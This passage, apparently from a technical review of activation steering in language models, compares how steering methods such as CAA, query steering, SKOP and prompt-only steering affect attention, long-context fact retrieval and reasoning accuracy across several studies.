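Rerouting should do more harm in long texts, because the small amounts of attention given to many low-scoring tokens add up. Suppose that, in one attention head, the token containing a needed fact scores 12 points higher than every other token. That token gets 0.99 of the attention among 1,000 other tokens and 0.91 among 16,000. If steering raises the other tokens' scores by 2, these shares fall to 0.96 and 0.58, respectively.

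Luo and colleagues tested this with a retrieval task in which the model has to find a fact hidden in a long text. At the same time, they steered Llama 3.1 8B to put its whole response in quotation marks, using the mean difference between prompts with and without that instruction. The table gives percentages for three of the five lengths they tested:

| | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
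|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact retrieved** | | | |
| No steering | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Attention input | 98.3 | 79.9 | 55.7 |
| Queries | 99.5 | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Queries with SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 88.2 |
| **Response in quotation marks** | | | |
| Attention input | 89.6 | 74.9 | 65.8 |
| Queries | 88.5 | 65.5 | 36.4 |
| Queries with SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 71.6 |

At 16,000 tokens, the model retrieved more facts with SKOP than with ordinary query steering and produced the quotation marks about twice as often. Protecting attention therefore improved steering at this length, although in short texts it lowered steering success by a few points. The test covers one model and one simple formatting task, and it doesn't include residual steering.

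### Why another benchmark found much smaller losses

Siu and colleagues found that steering hardly affected reasoning. Averaged over their three models, the typical change was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the behaviour they steered. When Luo and colleagues steered the residual stream, however, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 66.3% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Both groups used ARC-Challenge and Llama 3.1 8B, so neither the questions nor the model can explain the difference.

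Intervention strength probably explains most of the difference. Luo and colleagues applied CAA at every layer and chose the strength that steered best, regardless of its effect on other tasks. Siu and colleagues applied CAA at a single layer, with vectors of length one and strengths of at most 3. They also discarded any setting with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions, which is roughly equivalent to a shift from 50:50 to 71:29 between two options.

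This filter is only part of the reason. Even if dropping it doubled a one-point change, the result would still be far below 41 points. The range of strengths also limited the change. When Siu and colleagues used CAA to steer Llama against unsupported claims, dropping the filter raised the chosen strength only from 2 to 3, the highest value they allowed.

The type of answer also matters. A GSM8K problem takes several written steps, whereas the models in *SteeringSafety* had to answer reasoning questions immediately. Siu and colleagues also tested long contexts, where accuracy changed by at most 6.1 points. But Llama's unsteered accuracy on that test was only 26.1%, close to chance, so steering could not have lowered it much.

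The two studies therefore measure different points on the same trade-off. Weak steering at one layer reduced reasoning ability only slightly, but it often had only a small effect on the target too. Steering for the largest possible effect can destroy that ability. As Luo and colleagues strengthened ordinary query steering, utility fell steadily, ending close to zero for wealth-seeking and corrigibility. An engineer who also cared about utility would stop earlier, and should expect smaller losses than those in Luo and colleagues' main comparison.

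### Steering fewer tokens

Another way to protect attention is to leave most tokens unsteered. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train a vector for the residual stream and add it to only a few prompt tokens and no generated tokens. They report that on Gemma 2 2B this preserves attention patterns better than steering every token. When they trained the strength together with the direction, the method also scored higher on AxBench. It gave a better balance between general utility and resistance to prompts that try to suppress the steered concept.

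This method works mainly by changing the keys and values stored for the steered tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that a steered token's new key changes how much attention it receives, and its new value changes what it contributes. The change to the keys does not cancel here because only a few tokens receive it, so prompt-only steering can also draw attention away from needed tokens. But in the first attention layer after the intervention, an unsteered token's query stays the same, and so do the ratios between its attention weights on other unsteered tokens.
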